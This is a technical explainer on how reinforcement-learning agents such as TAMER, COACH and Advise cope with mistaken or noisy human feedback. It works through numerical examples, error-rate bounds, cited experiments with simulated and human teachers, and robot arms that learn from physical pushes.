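TAMER can also go wrong even when the teacher makes no mistake. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, a trainer taught a small wheeled robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. The trainer praised staying still with many rapid presses, which the system added up into one large signal. When the robot then saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer praised it once, it drove forward.

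Suppose, for example, that five quick presses gave staying still a score of 5, and driving forward has a score of 4. Averaging in one more praise, worth 1, lowers the score for staying still to 3, below the score for driving forward. The trainer was one of the paper's researchers and built the scenario to expose the problem, so the scenario doesn't show how often ordinary teachers would run into it.

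### COACH: a push on the policy

The same paper proposed an algorithm without this weakness, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, or COACH. The agent has no model of the teacher. It has a policy π with adjustable parameters θ, and each signal f changes the parameters directly:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Moving the parameters along the gradient, ∇ log π, makes the action just taken more likely. A positive signal moves them in that direction and a negative signal moves them in the opposite direction, so even weak praise makes the action more likely.

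Take a choice between only two actions, east and west, each with its own parameter, or logit. The probability of east is

$$\pi(\text{east}) = \frac{e^{\theta_E}}{e^{\theta_E} + e^{\theta_W}}$$

Both logits start at zero, so each action has a probability of 0.50. The gradient of log π(east) is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the east logit and −0.5 for the west logit. With a step size of 1, a false "bad" multiplies these by −1, which leaves the east logit at −0.5 and the west logit at 0.5. The probability of moving east then falls to 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27.

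A correct "good" on the next move east would raise the probability of east to 0.61, higher than before the mistake. If the gripper instead moves west and the teacher correctly presses "bad", the probability of east rises from 0.27 to 0.39, and a second such press raises it to 0.58.

The same mistake does much less harm later in training. When east has a probability of 0.95, the gradient for its logit is only 0.05, and a false "bad" lowers the probability to 0.945. But this protection depends on the update rule. In the COACH robot experiments, the update changed the chosen action's logit directly, because the robot learned faster that way. With that rule and the same step size, one false "bad" would lower the probability from 0.95 to 0.87.

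COACH handles delayed feedback by crediting each signal to the action a fixed number of steps earlier. On the wheeled robot, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds, the developers set this delay to six steps, or about 0.2 seconds. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, extended COACH to neural networks and found that a delay of one step, just over a second, worked for their task and trainers. A fixed delay credits the right action when the teacher's reaction time matches the setting, but if the teacher is consistently slower, it credits every signal to the wrong action.

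An eligibility trace softens the effect of a wrong signal by spreading each signal over earlier actions, with a weight that is multiplied by λ for each step back in time. For ordinary presses the developers used λ = 0.95, so the weight halves in about half a second. For a special "+4" reward they used 0.9999, which takes nearly four minutes to halve. They trained each behaviour in less than two minutes, so an accidental +4 would have reinforced almost everything the robot had done in the session, good and bad.

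COACH can also produce a poor policy when every signal is correct. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows that COACH ignores the discount factor and may settle on a policy that gives distant rewards too much weight. The paper proves that a variant, E-COACH, converges for several kinds of feedback, but assumes that the teacher is consistent.

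### Advise: a count of the evidence

Advise is the algorithm from *Policy Shaping* that Cederborg and colleagues tested with Pac-Man volunteers. If d is the number of praises for an action minus the number of punishments, the probability that the action is good is

$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{C^{d}}{C^{d} + (1-C)^{d}}$$

where C is the teacher's assumed consistency. With no signals, d is 0 and the probability is 0.5. At C = 0.7, each praise multiplies the odds that the action is good by 7/3, and each punishment divides them by the same amount.

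Three praises give a probability of 0.93. A false "bad" after them lowers d from 3 to 2 and the probability to 0.84. With no earlier feedback, the same false "bad" would give a probability of 0.30. The order of the signals does not matter, and one correct praise exactly cancels one false punishment.

The agent multiplies this probability by the probability Q-learning gives the action, then rescales the products so they add up to 1. If Q-learning still gives the gripper's five actions equal probabilities, the false "bad" reduces the chance of moving east from 20% to 13%.

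*Policy Shaping* also gives a stricter formula, which assumes that each state has only one best action. A "bad" for east then counts in favour of the other four actions, and the chance of moving east falls to about 10%. Praise for one good move likewise counts against another. If the cup lies to the south-east and the teacher praises east three times, the chance of moving south drops from 20% to 6%, although south is just as good and the teacher has not criticised it. The paper's experiments avoided this conflict by slightly reducing the reward for all but one of the best actions in a state.

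### What repetition repairs

One false signal matters less if correct ones follow. Suppose the correct feedback for an action is f, either +1 or −1, and each signal is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The teacher sends f with probability 1 − e and −f with probability e, so the average signal is

$$(1-e)\,f + e\,(-f) = (1-2e)\,f$$

Random errors shrink the average signal but don't reverse it as long as e is below 0.5. TAMER's predictions might settle at 0.4 and −0.4 instead of 1 and −1, for example, but the best action still has the highest prediction. COACH still takes full-sized steps, more of them in the right direction than in the wrong one. At e = 0.4, ten signals produce an average of six steps in the right direction and four in the wrong one, a net gain of only two steps.

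Shah and colleagues code a right action as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Random errors then change the average from f to e + (1 − 2e)f. The gap between right and wrong actions still shrinks by the same factor, 1 − 2e, but e is also added to every action's average.

How many signals does it take before the majority is reliable? Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value, gives an answer for n independent signals on one state-action pair:

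$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \le e^{-n(1-2e)^2/2}$$

The e at the base of the exponential is the constant 2.718, and the other e is the error rate. Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives n = 2 ln 20 / (1 − 2e)², or about 6/(1 − 2e)². The bound holds for any error rate below one half, but adding up the exact probabilities gives smaller values of n.

| Error rate e | Average signal, if f = +1 | Signals needed by Hoeffding's bound | Signals needed by exact calculation |
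|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 38 | 17 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 150 | just under 70 |
| 0.5 | 0 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

The number of signals needed grows slowly at first and then very fast as e rises, because 1 − 2e is squared in the denominator. These counts are for a single pair, so collecting 38 signals on all 80 pairs of the grid would take 3,040 presses, or about 25 minutes at two presses per second. Even then, with 95% confidence on each pair, the majority of signals could be wrong for up to four of the 80 pairs, on average. An agent can manage with fewer signals if it shares feedback between squares or needs to be right only along its usual routes.

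*CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) uses the law of large numbers to make the same argument, that with unlimited feedback the agent eventually learns the right policy if most labels are correct. *Policy Shaping* makes a stronger claim for Advise, that enough feedback will identify the best action as long as C is not 0.5. This includes feedback from teachers who are usually wrong, but only if the agent knows they are. For such a teacher, setting C to 0.3 makes the formula treat praise as evidence against an action, but leaving C at 0.7 would mislead the agent a little more with every signal.

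### When the same error comes back

All these results assume that errors are independent. The justification given for this in Advise assumes that the teacher knows the right answer and that noise in the channel sometimes changes the message. This describes a slip of the finger well, but not a teacher who mistakenly believes that moving east is wrong.

If this teacher punishes the move three times, d is −3 and Advise estimates a 0.07 probability that the move is good. After ten punishments the probability is 0.0002, so more feedback makes the agent more confident in the mistake. The 1 − 2e formula gives the same result if e is the error rate on this pair. When the teacher is always wrong here, e is 1 and the average signal is −f.

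As Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge, independence is only an approximation, and the resulting error can be large. If a teacher has misjudged 30% of all pairs and sticks to every judgement, the first "bad" leaves a 30% chance that the action is good. The next two add no information because the teacher was certain to repeat the verdict, so the probability after three presses should still be 0.30. Advise calculates 0.07 because it treats the repeated judgement as three independent pieces of evidence.

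Real teachers probably fall between these extremes, making some random slips and holding some fixed misconceptions. An agent could use a formula that allows for both, but the formula would require an estimate of how often errors repeat, which is harder to obtain than an overall error rate.

The task reward offers some protection. With reward shaping, a permanent false penalty of h lowers the value of moving east from 89 to 89 − h, which is still higher than the detour's 70.2 if h is below about 19. With Advise, Q-learning can outweigh the teacher's feedback. Cederborg and colleagues had Q-learning choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/1.5). With learned Q-values of 89 for east and 70.2 for the detour, this rule favours east by about 280,000 to 1, and even ten false punishments leave it ahead by more than 100 to 1. TAMER and the basic version of COACH lack this protection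 because they don't use a task reward. TAMER's prediction for the move settles at −1, and COACH drives the probability of the move towards zero.

But the task reward can help only after the agent has tried the move. If all five actions still have equal Q-values when the agent receives the ten false punishments, the gripper then moves east from this square about once in 10,000 visits. As the agent learns the detour, the detour's value rises, and the agent becomes even less likely to try moving east.

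### Is wrong punishment worse than wrong praise?

Mistaken punishment should affect the agent for longer than mistaken praise, because the agent takes a punished action less often and the teacher has fewer chances to correct the mistake, whereas the agent repeats a praised action and the teacher can soon see the result and give negative feedback.

Whether they do depends on how the agent explores. One measure is the average number of visits to the square before the gripper repeats the misjudged action, assuming no feedback arrives in between. In the table, TAMER, COACH and Advise start with no preference among the five actions. Q-learning starts with the correct values, h = 100 and α = 0.5, and picks a random action on 10% of moves.

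| Learner | After one wrong punishment | After one wrong praise |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER, always taking the best prediction | never | 1 visit |
| Q-learning with 10% random moves | 50 visits | 1.1 visits |
| COACH, step size 1 | 12 visits | 2.5 visits |
| Advise, C = 0.7 | 7.7 visits | 3.9 visits |

A false punishment rules out another attempt at the action if the learner never explores, as with Warnell and colleagues' agent, which always takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. For learners that keep exploring, a false punishment only delays the next attempt. The delay is shortest for Advise, because a single press at C = 0.7 counts as weak evidence in its formula.

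Correct feedback on other actions narrows the gap further. If the teacher punishes each of the four alternatives, TAMER's predictions for all five actions are −1, and the gripper has to choose among them at random. It would then return to the wrongly punished move after nine visits on average. With COACH and only two actions, the asymmetry disappears. Praising west changes the logits exactly as punishing east does, and either one lowers the probability of moving east from 0.50 to 0.27.

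Later in training with COACH, false praise can come to affect the learner more than false criticism, because a single "good" strengthens an action more the rarer that action is. When east has a probability of 0.95, a false "bad" barely changes it. But if the gripper happens to move west and the teacher wrongly praises it, the probability of west rises from 0.05 to 0.26.

The argument also depends on someone still being there to correct wrong praise. A teacher who has used up the feedback budget, or who praises nearly everything, won't correct it. A task reward can do so instead, since it lowers the estimated value of a wrongly praised action every time the agent repeats it. But where the praise itself counts as reward, the agent may collect more reward by repeating a loop of actions than by reaching the goal. Repetition also gives the teacher a chance to correct wrong praise, but if the praised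 action breaks something, repeating it does damage.

In the Pac-Man experiments, a Q-learning agent that kept exploring mastered both boards despite the simulated teacher's false punishments. This is limited evidence that such learners can overcome mistaken feedback, because the agent could win by the teacher's own route and never needed to retry the moves the teacher had punished.

A stricter test would compare the effect of punishing the only good move in some states with the effect of an equal number of false praises. Li and colleagues' experiments can't separate the two effects, because they flip praise and punishment with the same probability.

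## How much learning is lost as errors increase

If errors are random, the number of signals an agent needs should rise slowly at first and then steeply as the error rate e approaches one half, because the errors multiply the average signal by 1 − 2e. Researchers mostly test this with simulated teachers, since they can't set a person's error rate. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes a 2011 experiment in which an agent treated each piece of feedback as a reward of +0.5 or −0.5. The agent learned useful policies from consistent feedback and worse ones as the feedback became less consistent, a loss that later experiments measured.

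### Rare and accurate, or frequent and unreliable

*Policy Shaping* separately varied how often the teacher gave feedback and how often that feedback was right. A person labelled the best action in every state, and a program used those labels to generate feedback on the agent's moves, with set rates for omitted and incorrect feedback. The agent learned small versions of Pac-Man (two pellets and one ghost on a 5-by-5 grid) and Frogger (two cars and two water hazards on a 4-by-4 grid). Each run lasted 300 games, and the learning curves average 500 runs.

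The experiment compared Advise with three other ways of using feedback. Reward shaping adds the feedback to the task reward, and action biasing adds it to the stored values only when the agent chooses an action. Control sharing sometimes takes the action with the best feedback and otherwise lets Q-learning choose. In the table, 0 means the agent earned as much as it would have without a teacher, and 1 is the most it could have earned. Each cell gives Pac-Man first and Frogger second.

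| Method | Every action, always right | Half of actions, 80% right | One action in ten, always right | Every action, 55% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 / 0.45 | 0.13 / 0.22 | 0.21 / 0.16 | −0.01 / 0.02 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 / 0.16 | 0.25 / 0.09 | 0.16 / 0.04 | −0.33 / 0.05 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 / 0.11 | 0.17 / 0.05 | 0.14 / 0.03 | −0.47 / 0 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 / 0.07 | −0.18 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 | −2.87 / −0.32 |

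(The published table prints the settings of the last two columns the wrong way round. The headings here follow the paper's text and learning curves.)

A teacher who rarely gives feedback but is always right helped every method at least a little. A teacher who judged every action and was right 55% of the time helped almost none of them. Information theory explains most of this. If "good" and "bad" are equally likely beforehand, a verdict with error rate e carries

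$$1 + e\log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

bits. That is 1 bit for a perfect verdict, 0.28 for one that is right 80% of the time, and only 0.007 for one that is right 55% of the time. Per action taken, the four teachers therefore supply about 1, 0.14, 0.10 and 0.007 bits. Advise's scores follow roughly the same order, with the two middle teachers close together.

The other methods fell below zero in Pac-Man because they gave too much weight to the unreliable teacher's feedback. In control sharing, a single signal was enough to make the agent choose its action entirely from the feedback, which was nearly random. The feedback's influence then faded by only 0.001 per time step.

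The comparison favours Advise somewhat, because it had an estimate of the teacher's consistency while the other methods kept settings that the researchers had tuned for a perfect teacher. In a follow-up test, they varied the feedback weight in action biasing. A weight of 1,000 helped in Pac-Man when the teacher judged half of the actions and was right 80% of the time. When the teacher was right only 55% of the time, the same weight pushed learning far below the no-teacher level, and a weight of zero worked best. So some of the loss in the last column comes from the weight, not just the errors.

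The size of the task matters too. On a 6-by-6 Frogger board with four cars and 33,360 states, the teacher who was right 80% of the time still helped Advise. The other three methods learned about as fast as they would have without feedback, because the feedback's influence faded long before the agent finished learning.

### When the teacher only guesses

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, found that an agent can do much worse with feedback that is right half the time, and so carries no information, than with no teacher. They used Cart-Pole, where the agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. It earns +1 for each step that the pole stays up, for at most 200 steps. A simulated teacher recommended one action, and the agent scored that action at +10 and the other at −10. Each result averages 20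 runs of 2,000 episodes.

With a recommendation on every step and C = 0.5, control sharing never converged. Action biasing, reward shaping and a fourth method, which adds the feedback to the stored values, all did far worse than plain Q-learning. The wrong and right signals cancel out on average, but each is ten times as large as the reward for keeping the pole up, and the agent has to learn despite that noise.

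When Yu and colleagues raised C to 0.51, reward shaping did slightly better than Q-learning, but with only 20 runs per setting, chance could explain the small advantage. It seems doubtful that the result shows, as they inferred, that even a tiny gain in accuracy matters. By Hoeffding's bound, an agent would need about 15,000 signals on a state-action pair to trust the majority at this error rate. The whole run provides at most 400,000 signals, enough for about 27 pairs, in a task where the pole's angle varies continuously.

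The same four methods all learned faster than Q-learning in Cart-Pole with a teacher who gave advice on one step in a hundred and was right 80% of the time. The same teacher made almost no difference in Pac-Man.

Yu and colleagues also tested C = 0.55 in Pac-Man, with advice on every step, and their results seem to contradict *Policy Shaping*. Control sharing and action biasing did better than Q-learning, although both had done worse than it in the earlier experiment. One likely reason is that Yu and colleagues' teacher recommended moves, while the teacher in *Policy Shaping* judged whether the agent's moves were right or wrong. A verdict that is right 55% of the time is barely better than a coin toss, but Pac-Man has four possible moves, so a random recommendation would be right only 25% of the time. If the wrong recommendations are spread evenly over the other three moves, a recommendation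 that is right 55% of the time carries about 0.29 bits, about 40 times as much as the verdict. Yu and colleagues also trained for 30,000 games instead of 300, which gave the agent far more time to recover from bad advice.

An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of possible answers. Praise and punishment become worthless as a signal when 50% of them are wrong, but advice on which of four moves to make becomes worthless only at 75%, if the errors are spread evenly across the three wrong moves.

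### How learning slows before it fails

*Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020) measured how long learning takes at several error rates. One simulated robot sorted objects by picking them up and placing them on the correct side of a table, which takes four steps. Another found its way through a maze where it could be up to 24 steps from the goal. After every action, a simulated teacher gave a "correct" or "wrong" signal, and the robot raised or lowered its preference for that action by a fixed amount.

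The researchers ran 1,000 training sessions per setting and reported the number of steps by which 99% of the sessions that converged had converged. This is nearly the worst case, which is useful to know when a person has to supervise the robot. The last column shows the expected slowdown if the number of signals needed grows with 1/(1 − 2e)², as in Hoeffding's bound.

| Wrong feedback | Sorting, steps | Maze, steps | Slowdown in sorting | Slowdown in maze | Slowdown by the bound |
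|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 503 | 393 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 892 | 871 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 4,065 | 5,681 | 8.1 | 14.5 | 6.3 |
| 50% | did not converge | did not converge | – | – | no number is enough |

The measured slowdown has the shape the bound predicts but is larger. This may be partly because a robot can't complete the task reliably until it has the right preference in every state on its route, so the time it needs depends on the state where chance errors delay learning most. Najar and colleagues tested no error rates between 30% and 50%, where the bound rises most steeply.

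Slow learning from a poor teacher may still be faster than learning without one. In the maze, a robot that learned from the task reward alone needed about 25,000 steps, and even feedback that was wrong 30% of the time cut this by more than three quarters. The comparison was less favourable to feedback in the sorting task, where the reward-only robot needed 2,476 steps in the sessions that reached the four-step solution, though 716 of the 1,000 sessions never did.

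With random feedback (50% errors), a robot that also received a task reward failed to converge in either task, even though the reward alone was enough to solve the maze in every session. The feedback came after every action, and its effect on the robot's preferences far outweighed that of the reward. Najar and colleagues expect the reward to have more influence when feedback is sparse.

The researchers also gave the robot instructions about which action to take, and the robot had to learn what they meant. They made some of the instructions wrong but kept the feedback correct. Correct instructions cut the sorting task from 503 steps to 103 and the maze from 393 to 39. With 30% of instructions wrong, the maze took 253 steps, but sorting took 568, slightly more than with no instructions. At 50%, the figures were 1,011 and 1,756. The robot still learned both tasks, but more slowly than it would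 have without instructions.

The robot tolerated wrong instructions better than wrong feedback, for three reasons. It could still learn the task from the feedback, which was correct. The wrong instructions were spread over several alternatives, so the right one could remain the most common. The simulated teacher could also see which instruction the robot had stored for each state, and kept correcting it until it was right. A person could do this only if the robot displayed its memory.

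### Why the feedback budget matters

Najar and colleagues' teacher could give unlimited feedback, but the teacher in Li and colleagues' experiments sometimes had a limited feedback budget, and that limit largely determined whether the agent could cope with errors. The learner was Deep COACH, the neural-network version of COACH, and it had no access to the task reward. Li and colleagues trained an expert policy for each task, had a program praise the agent when it chose the expert's action and punish it otherwise, and then flipped each signal independently with a probability of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40%. They ran every experiment with ten random seeds.

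In Cart Pole, more errors always meant lower reward or slower learning. With unlimited feedback, the agent still learned at every error rate, though slowly at 40%. When feedback was limited to 1,000 signals, its performance fell sharply as errors increased, and over time it lost what it had learned.

The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, where the agent fires three thrusters to land a spacecraft. With unlimited feedback, the agent still learned, though less well as errors increased. When feedback was limited to 5,000 signals, its performance deteriorated and it eventually unlearned the task.

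In Door Key, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It can score up to 1, and it scores less the longer it takes. At 40% errors, the score reached about 0.4 after 50,000 steps with unlimited feedback and settled around 0.2 with a limited budget. An untrained agent sometimes reaches the goal by chance and scores above zero, so a score of 0.2 may include little learning, even though the loss looks milder than in the other tasks.

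In further tests with a limited budget, Li and colleagues gave some Deep COACH agents a small set of correct labels to start with. At 20% errors, these agents performed well in Cart Pole and Door Key but scored below the 200 that counts as success in Lunar Lander. At 30%, Deep COACH was highly unstable in Cart Pole, and at 40% it failed to learn, with or without the correct labels. Deep TAMER, which learns to predict the teacher's feedback, also did badly in Cart Pole at 30%, so the problem is not specific to COACH.

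The budget matters so much partly because each wrong signal replaces one correct signal and cancels another. At 40% errors, an agent would need 5,000 signals to get the same surplus of correct over wrong signals as 1,000 perfect ones provide. It would need even more to be equally sure which signal is in the majority in each state, because that number grows with 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate.

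| Error rate | Net correct signals out of 1,000 | Signals for the same net push as 1,000 perfect ones | Signals if the need grows with 1/(1 − 2e)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 1,250 | about 1,560 |
| 20% | 600 | about 1,670 | about 2,780 |
| 30% | 400 | 2,500 | 6,250 |
| 40% | 200 | 5,000 | 25,000 |

These are rough estimates, because a neural network shares what it learns between similar states, but they show why the experiment was so sensitive to errors. Li and colleagues chose a budget of 1,000 signals because it was just enough for a perfect teacher, which left almost no room for mistakes. With 1,000 correct signals, the Cart Pole agent improved smoothly to nearly the maximum score, but with 750 it did not. With 5,000 signals in the same task, the agent would probably have looked far more robust.

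A shortage of correct signals explains why an agent stops improving, but not why it gets worse. A likely cause is that the agent keeps training on old feedback. In Cart Pole it received one signal every ten steps, so its budget of 1,000 signals ran out after 10,000 steps. The agent stores its feedback and draws 256 signals at a time for each update. Once all 1,000 are stored, any given mistake appears in about a quarter of the updates. With unlimited feedback, new and mostly correct signals keep arriving about similar situations. After a limited budget runs out, the agent keeps reusing the same 400 wrong signals, and the network can eventually memorise them. This repetition makes random errors act much more like systematic ones. Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation, which would require stopping the updates when the feedback stops.

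In Pac-Man, Yu and colleagues found that a teacher's feedback budget helped far more when used early in training than when spread over the whole run or saved for the end. But early mistakes can do the most damage to a COACH agent. Yu and colleagues didn't vary the error rate along with the timing, so their results don't establish whether an inaccurate teacher should also start early.

### Equal error rates, unequal losses

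All these experiments flip signals with the same probability everywhere, but people make more mistakes when a judgement is hard. Many hard judgements are between options of similar value, where a mistake does little harm.

Suppose two simulated teachers compare recordings from the cup-grasping grid. A direct route with a successful grasp scores 97, a route with a short detour scores 95, and a route that ends in a missed grasp scores −13. Half of the comparisons pair the direct route with the detour, and half pair it with the missed grasp. The first teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time on both kinds of comparison. The second misjudges each score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points, then picks the recording that seems better. The second teacher gets the detour comparison wrong 39% of the time and almost never prefers the missed grasp.

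| Simulated teacher | Overall error rate | Average reward lost per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 10% of all answers | 10% | 5.6 |
| Misjudges the scores slightly | 19% | 0.4 |

If the agent adopts whichever behaviour the teacher prefers, the teacher who makes nearly twice as many errors does about a fourteenth as much harm. Simulating errors by flipping all feedback with the same probability can therefore overstate the harm from ordinary human uncertainty. It can also understate the harm from a misconception, which repeated feedback from the same teacher does not correct.

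In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) used the more realistic approach for comparisons. They added noise to the underlying rewards and then worked out which recording the teacher would prefer, so mostly close comparisons flipped. They note that Christiano and colleagues, whose 2017 work underlies much of today's learning from preferences, simulated human error by flipping 10% of the answers.

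The researchers wanted to apply noise consistently to six types of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (a value for a group of similar states and actions) and comparisons between two descriptions. Without noise, the two kinds of description generally worked best across ten simulated tasks, including walking robots and highway driving, but demonstrations did better in a swimming task.

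Equal noise levels are hard to compare across such different signals. At a noise level of 0.1, a rating shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of one point on the ten-point scale. For a description, the standard deviation is a tenth of the range of values over all the groups. In a demonstration, every state and action shifts by about a tenth of its usual spread. None of these settings fixes the share of signals that are wrong. For comparisons, that share depends on how many pairs are close in reward. Metz and colleagues leave out pairs whose rewards differ by less than 10% of the standard deviation, which are the ones a person would most often get wrong. A ranking of feedback types at the same noise level therefore partly reflects how noise is defined for each type. To compare the types fairly, researchers would have to measure how often people err with each one.

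Metz and colleagues also found that when they added noise, their learned reward models' error on held-out data kept falling during training. This suggests that the models were still learning, but an agent can still go wrong by exploiting the few places where a model is mistaken.

### Simulated teachers and people

B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark by Lee, Smith and colleagues, offers a wider range of simulated teachers for learning from comparisons. Each bases its answers on the true task reward but departs from the perfect answer in one way.

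| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability |
| Stochastic | Errs more often the closer the two recordings are in reward |
| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of each recording |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if neither recording is good enough |
| Undecided | Calls the recordings equal if they are close in reward |

The short-sighted teacher makes systematic errors, which flipping cannot produce. For example, it may prefer a robot that stumbles and then recovers over one that walks steadily and trips at the end, however long the steady walk was. But every teacher works from the task reward, so none misunderstands the task. They also watch finished recordings, so they can't press a button late. They don't raise their standards as the agent improves or praise it for trying.

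A simulated teacher can give flawed feedback even when no errors are added. Cederborg and colleagues found this in Pac-Man, where a program with only one winning strategy criticised other ways of winning. Yu and colleagues later found that their simulated teacher also did worse than real people, even when both gave their feedback early in training. It almost never suggested moving towards the ghost, although people sometimes suggested it to reach food sooner. Li and colleagues' program punished every action that differed from the expert's. Where several actions are equally good, some of its signals are therefore wrong even at an error rate of "0%", and flipping signals at random would correct some of them.

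Yu and colleagues' experiment with people also shows why researchers rely on programs to stand in for human teachers. Ten volunteers each trained agents five times, and each run took 60 to 90 minutes. At that rate, repeating one setting of the *Policy Shaping* experiment 500 times with people would take at least 500 hours.

The volunteers gave feedback on about 1% of the steps. In Pac-Man, this helped most when it acted directly on the agent's choices, through action biasing or control sharing. In Cart-Pole, every method did only slightly better than Q-learning. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the mental effort of judging a continuously moving pole, which would lead to more mistakes. They didn't measure the volunteers' error rates, so their results can't be placed on a curve from the simulations. When a Cart-Pole volunteer stopped responding, the program also kept repeating their last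 advice, so one late or mistaken press could affect many steps in a row.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* tested its method, R4, with both simulated and human ratings. R4 learns a reward function from recordings that a teacher has sorted into classes such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". With simulated ratings, it matched or beat existing methods for learning from ratings and preferences. With ratings from people on two robot tasks, it again beat an earlier rating-based method, although results varied substantially from person to person. The simulations therefore predicted which of the two methods would do better with people, which supports their use, but they could not have predicted this variation.

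The paper's mathematical guarantees assume that nobody puts a recording in the wrong class. The effect of a misplaced recording depends on the size of the class it is put in. At each training step, R4 draws one recording from every class and adjusts the reward function until their predicted scores are in the right order, so a recording in a small class is drawn more often. If one of 100 recordings is misplaced, the error rate is 1%, but the mistake affects about 2% of the training steps if the recording is in a class of 50 and every step if it is alone in its class.

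## Corrections that change more than the teacher meant

A robot arm is polishing a metal panel when a worker sees that it is about to miss a patch near the edge. The worker pushes the arm sideways, which moves the tool to the patch but also presses it harder against the panel. The worker meant to change only the path, but if the robot learns from everything that changed, it will also learn to press harder.

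Path and force are hard to separate in robotic polishing. According to *Adaptive Tuning of Robotic Polishing Skills based on Force Feedback Model* (2023), the force depends on the depth and area of contact and on how fast the tool and workpiece rotate against each other, among other things. Hagenow, Senft and colleagues note in *Corrective Shared Autonomy for Addressing Task Variability* (2021) that a sander can scorch a surface if it presses too hard.

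The worker's mistake is a slip, but an error rate describes it poorly because the push gives the right path but the wrong force, while a mistaken "bad" is entirely wrong. Most pushes on a robot arm with many joints probably change something by accident. Counting all of these as wrong would give an error rate near 100%, even though a robot could learn a lot from them.

### How a robot learns from a push

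Many robots give way when someone pushes them, then return to the planned path without learning from the push. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) argue in *Physical Interaction as Communication* that people usually push a robot because it is doing the task wrong, so the push is evidence of what they want. In their test, ten people needed less force and time to correct a robot that learned from pushes than one that only gave way.

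The robot describes a path by its *features*, such as the cup's height above the table or its distance from a person. Each feature has a weight, and the robot plans the path with the highest weighted sum of features, θ·Φ(ξ), where ξ is the path, Φ(ξ) is its list of features and θ is the list of weights. The person knows the right weights, but the robot has only an estimate of them.

A push acts at one moment, so the robot first works out what it implies for the whole path:

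$$\xi_h = \xi_r + \mu A^{-1} U_h$$

Here ξ_r is the planned path and ξ_h is the path the robot assumes the person wants. U_h is the person's push, which is zero except at the moment they push, and μ sets how far a given force bends the path. The matrix A links each point to its neighbours. With the matrix Losey and colleagues used, the shift is largest where the person pushed and shrinks evenly to zero at both ends. If a push halfway along the path shifts that point by 10 cm, the point a quarter of the way along shifts by 5 cm.

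The robot then compares the features of the two paths and changes its weights by the difference, multiplied by a learning rate α:

$$\theta_{new} = \theta_{old} + \alpha\,\big[\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\big]$$

The rule assumes that the person's path is better than the robot's and that the true weights are probably close to the robot's initial estimate θ₀. After one push, the robot chooses the θ that maximizes the new path's score minus the old path's score, minus a penalty of ‖θ − θ₀‖²/2α for moving away from θ₀. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update. If the push increases a feature, the feature's weight also increases, whether or not the person meant to change that feature.

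### A cup that comes too close

Suppose a robot carries a cup along a table where someone is sitting. Halfway along, the person pushes the cup down 10 cm and accidentally pulls it 4 cm nearer.

Suppose the two features are closeness to the table and closeness to the person, averaged over the path, with one metre counting as 1. The shift shrinks to zero at both ends, so the averages change by half the peak shift, which is 0.05 for the table and 0.02 for the person. Both weights start at 0, and α is 10. The true weights are 0.5 for the table and 0 for the person, who doesn't mind how near the cup is.

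The rule gives weights of 0.5 and 0.2. The robot has learned the correct preference about height, but it has also inferred that the person likes the cup to be close. It replans with both weights, so the cup may come nearer on parts of the route that the person never corrected.

Losey and colleagues call this rule *all-at-once* learning. Their alternative, *one-at-a-time* learning, assumes that a person means to change only one feature at any moment. Ideally, the robot would calculate how its path would change if each weight changed alone, then choose the feature that best explains the push. That takes too long while someone is holding the arm, so the robot instead updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. At the next moment it can choose a different feature.

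For the cup, 0.05 is more than 0.02, so the robot updates only the table weight and ends up with the correct values, 0.5 and 0.

The features must share a scale before one can be said to have changed most. Losey and colleagues scaled theirs to be equally sensitive. On the polishing arm, a designer would have to decide how many newtons of force count as much as 10 cm of path, and that decision could determine which change the robot learns from.

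### A biased simulated teacher and twelve people

Losey and colleagues first compared the rules in a simulation with the same true and initial weights as the cup example. Both rules gave the same result when the simulated teacher pushed perfectly. The researchers then added random errors with a bias towards the teacher's body, so that a push towards the table also tended to pull the cup closer. Over 100 simulations, the teacher had to correct the all-at-once robot in an average of 5.24 time steps and the one-at-a-time robot in 3.56, about a third fewer. With the all-at-once robot, the teacher spent some of the extra effort undoing what the early pushes had taught by accident.

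This bias is systematic, so it does not cancel out over many pushes. If every 10 cm drop comes with a 4 cm pull, all-at-once learning adds 40% as much to the person weight as to the table weight each time.

One-at-a-time learning can filter out much of this bias even when the accidental movement varies. Suppose the accidental sideways movement towards the person averages 4 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, while the drop is always 10 cm. The sideways movement exceeds the drop in about 12% of pushes, and the robot then learns only from the accident. Even so, the person weight grows on average only about 16% as fast as the table weight.

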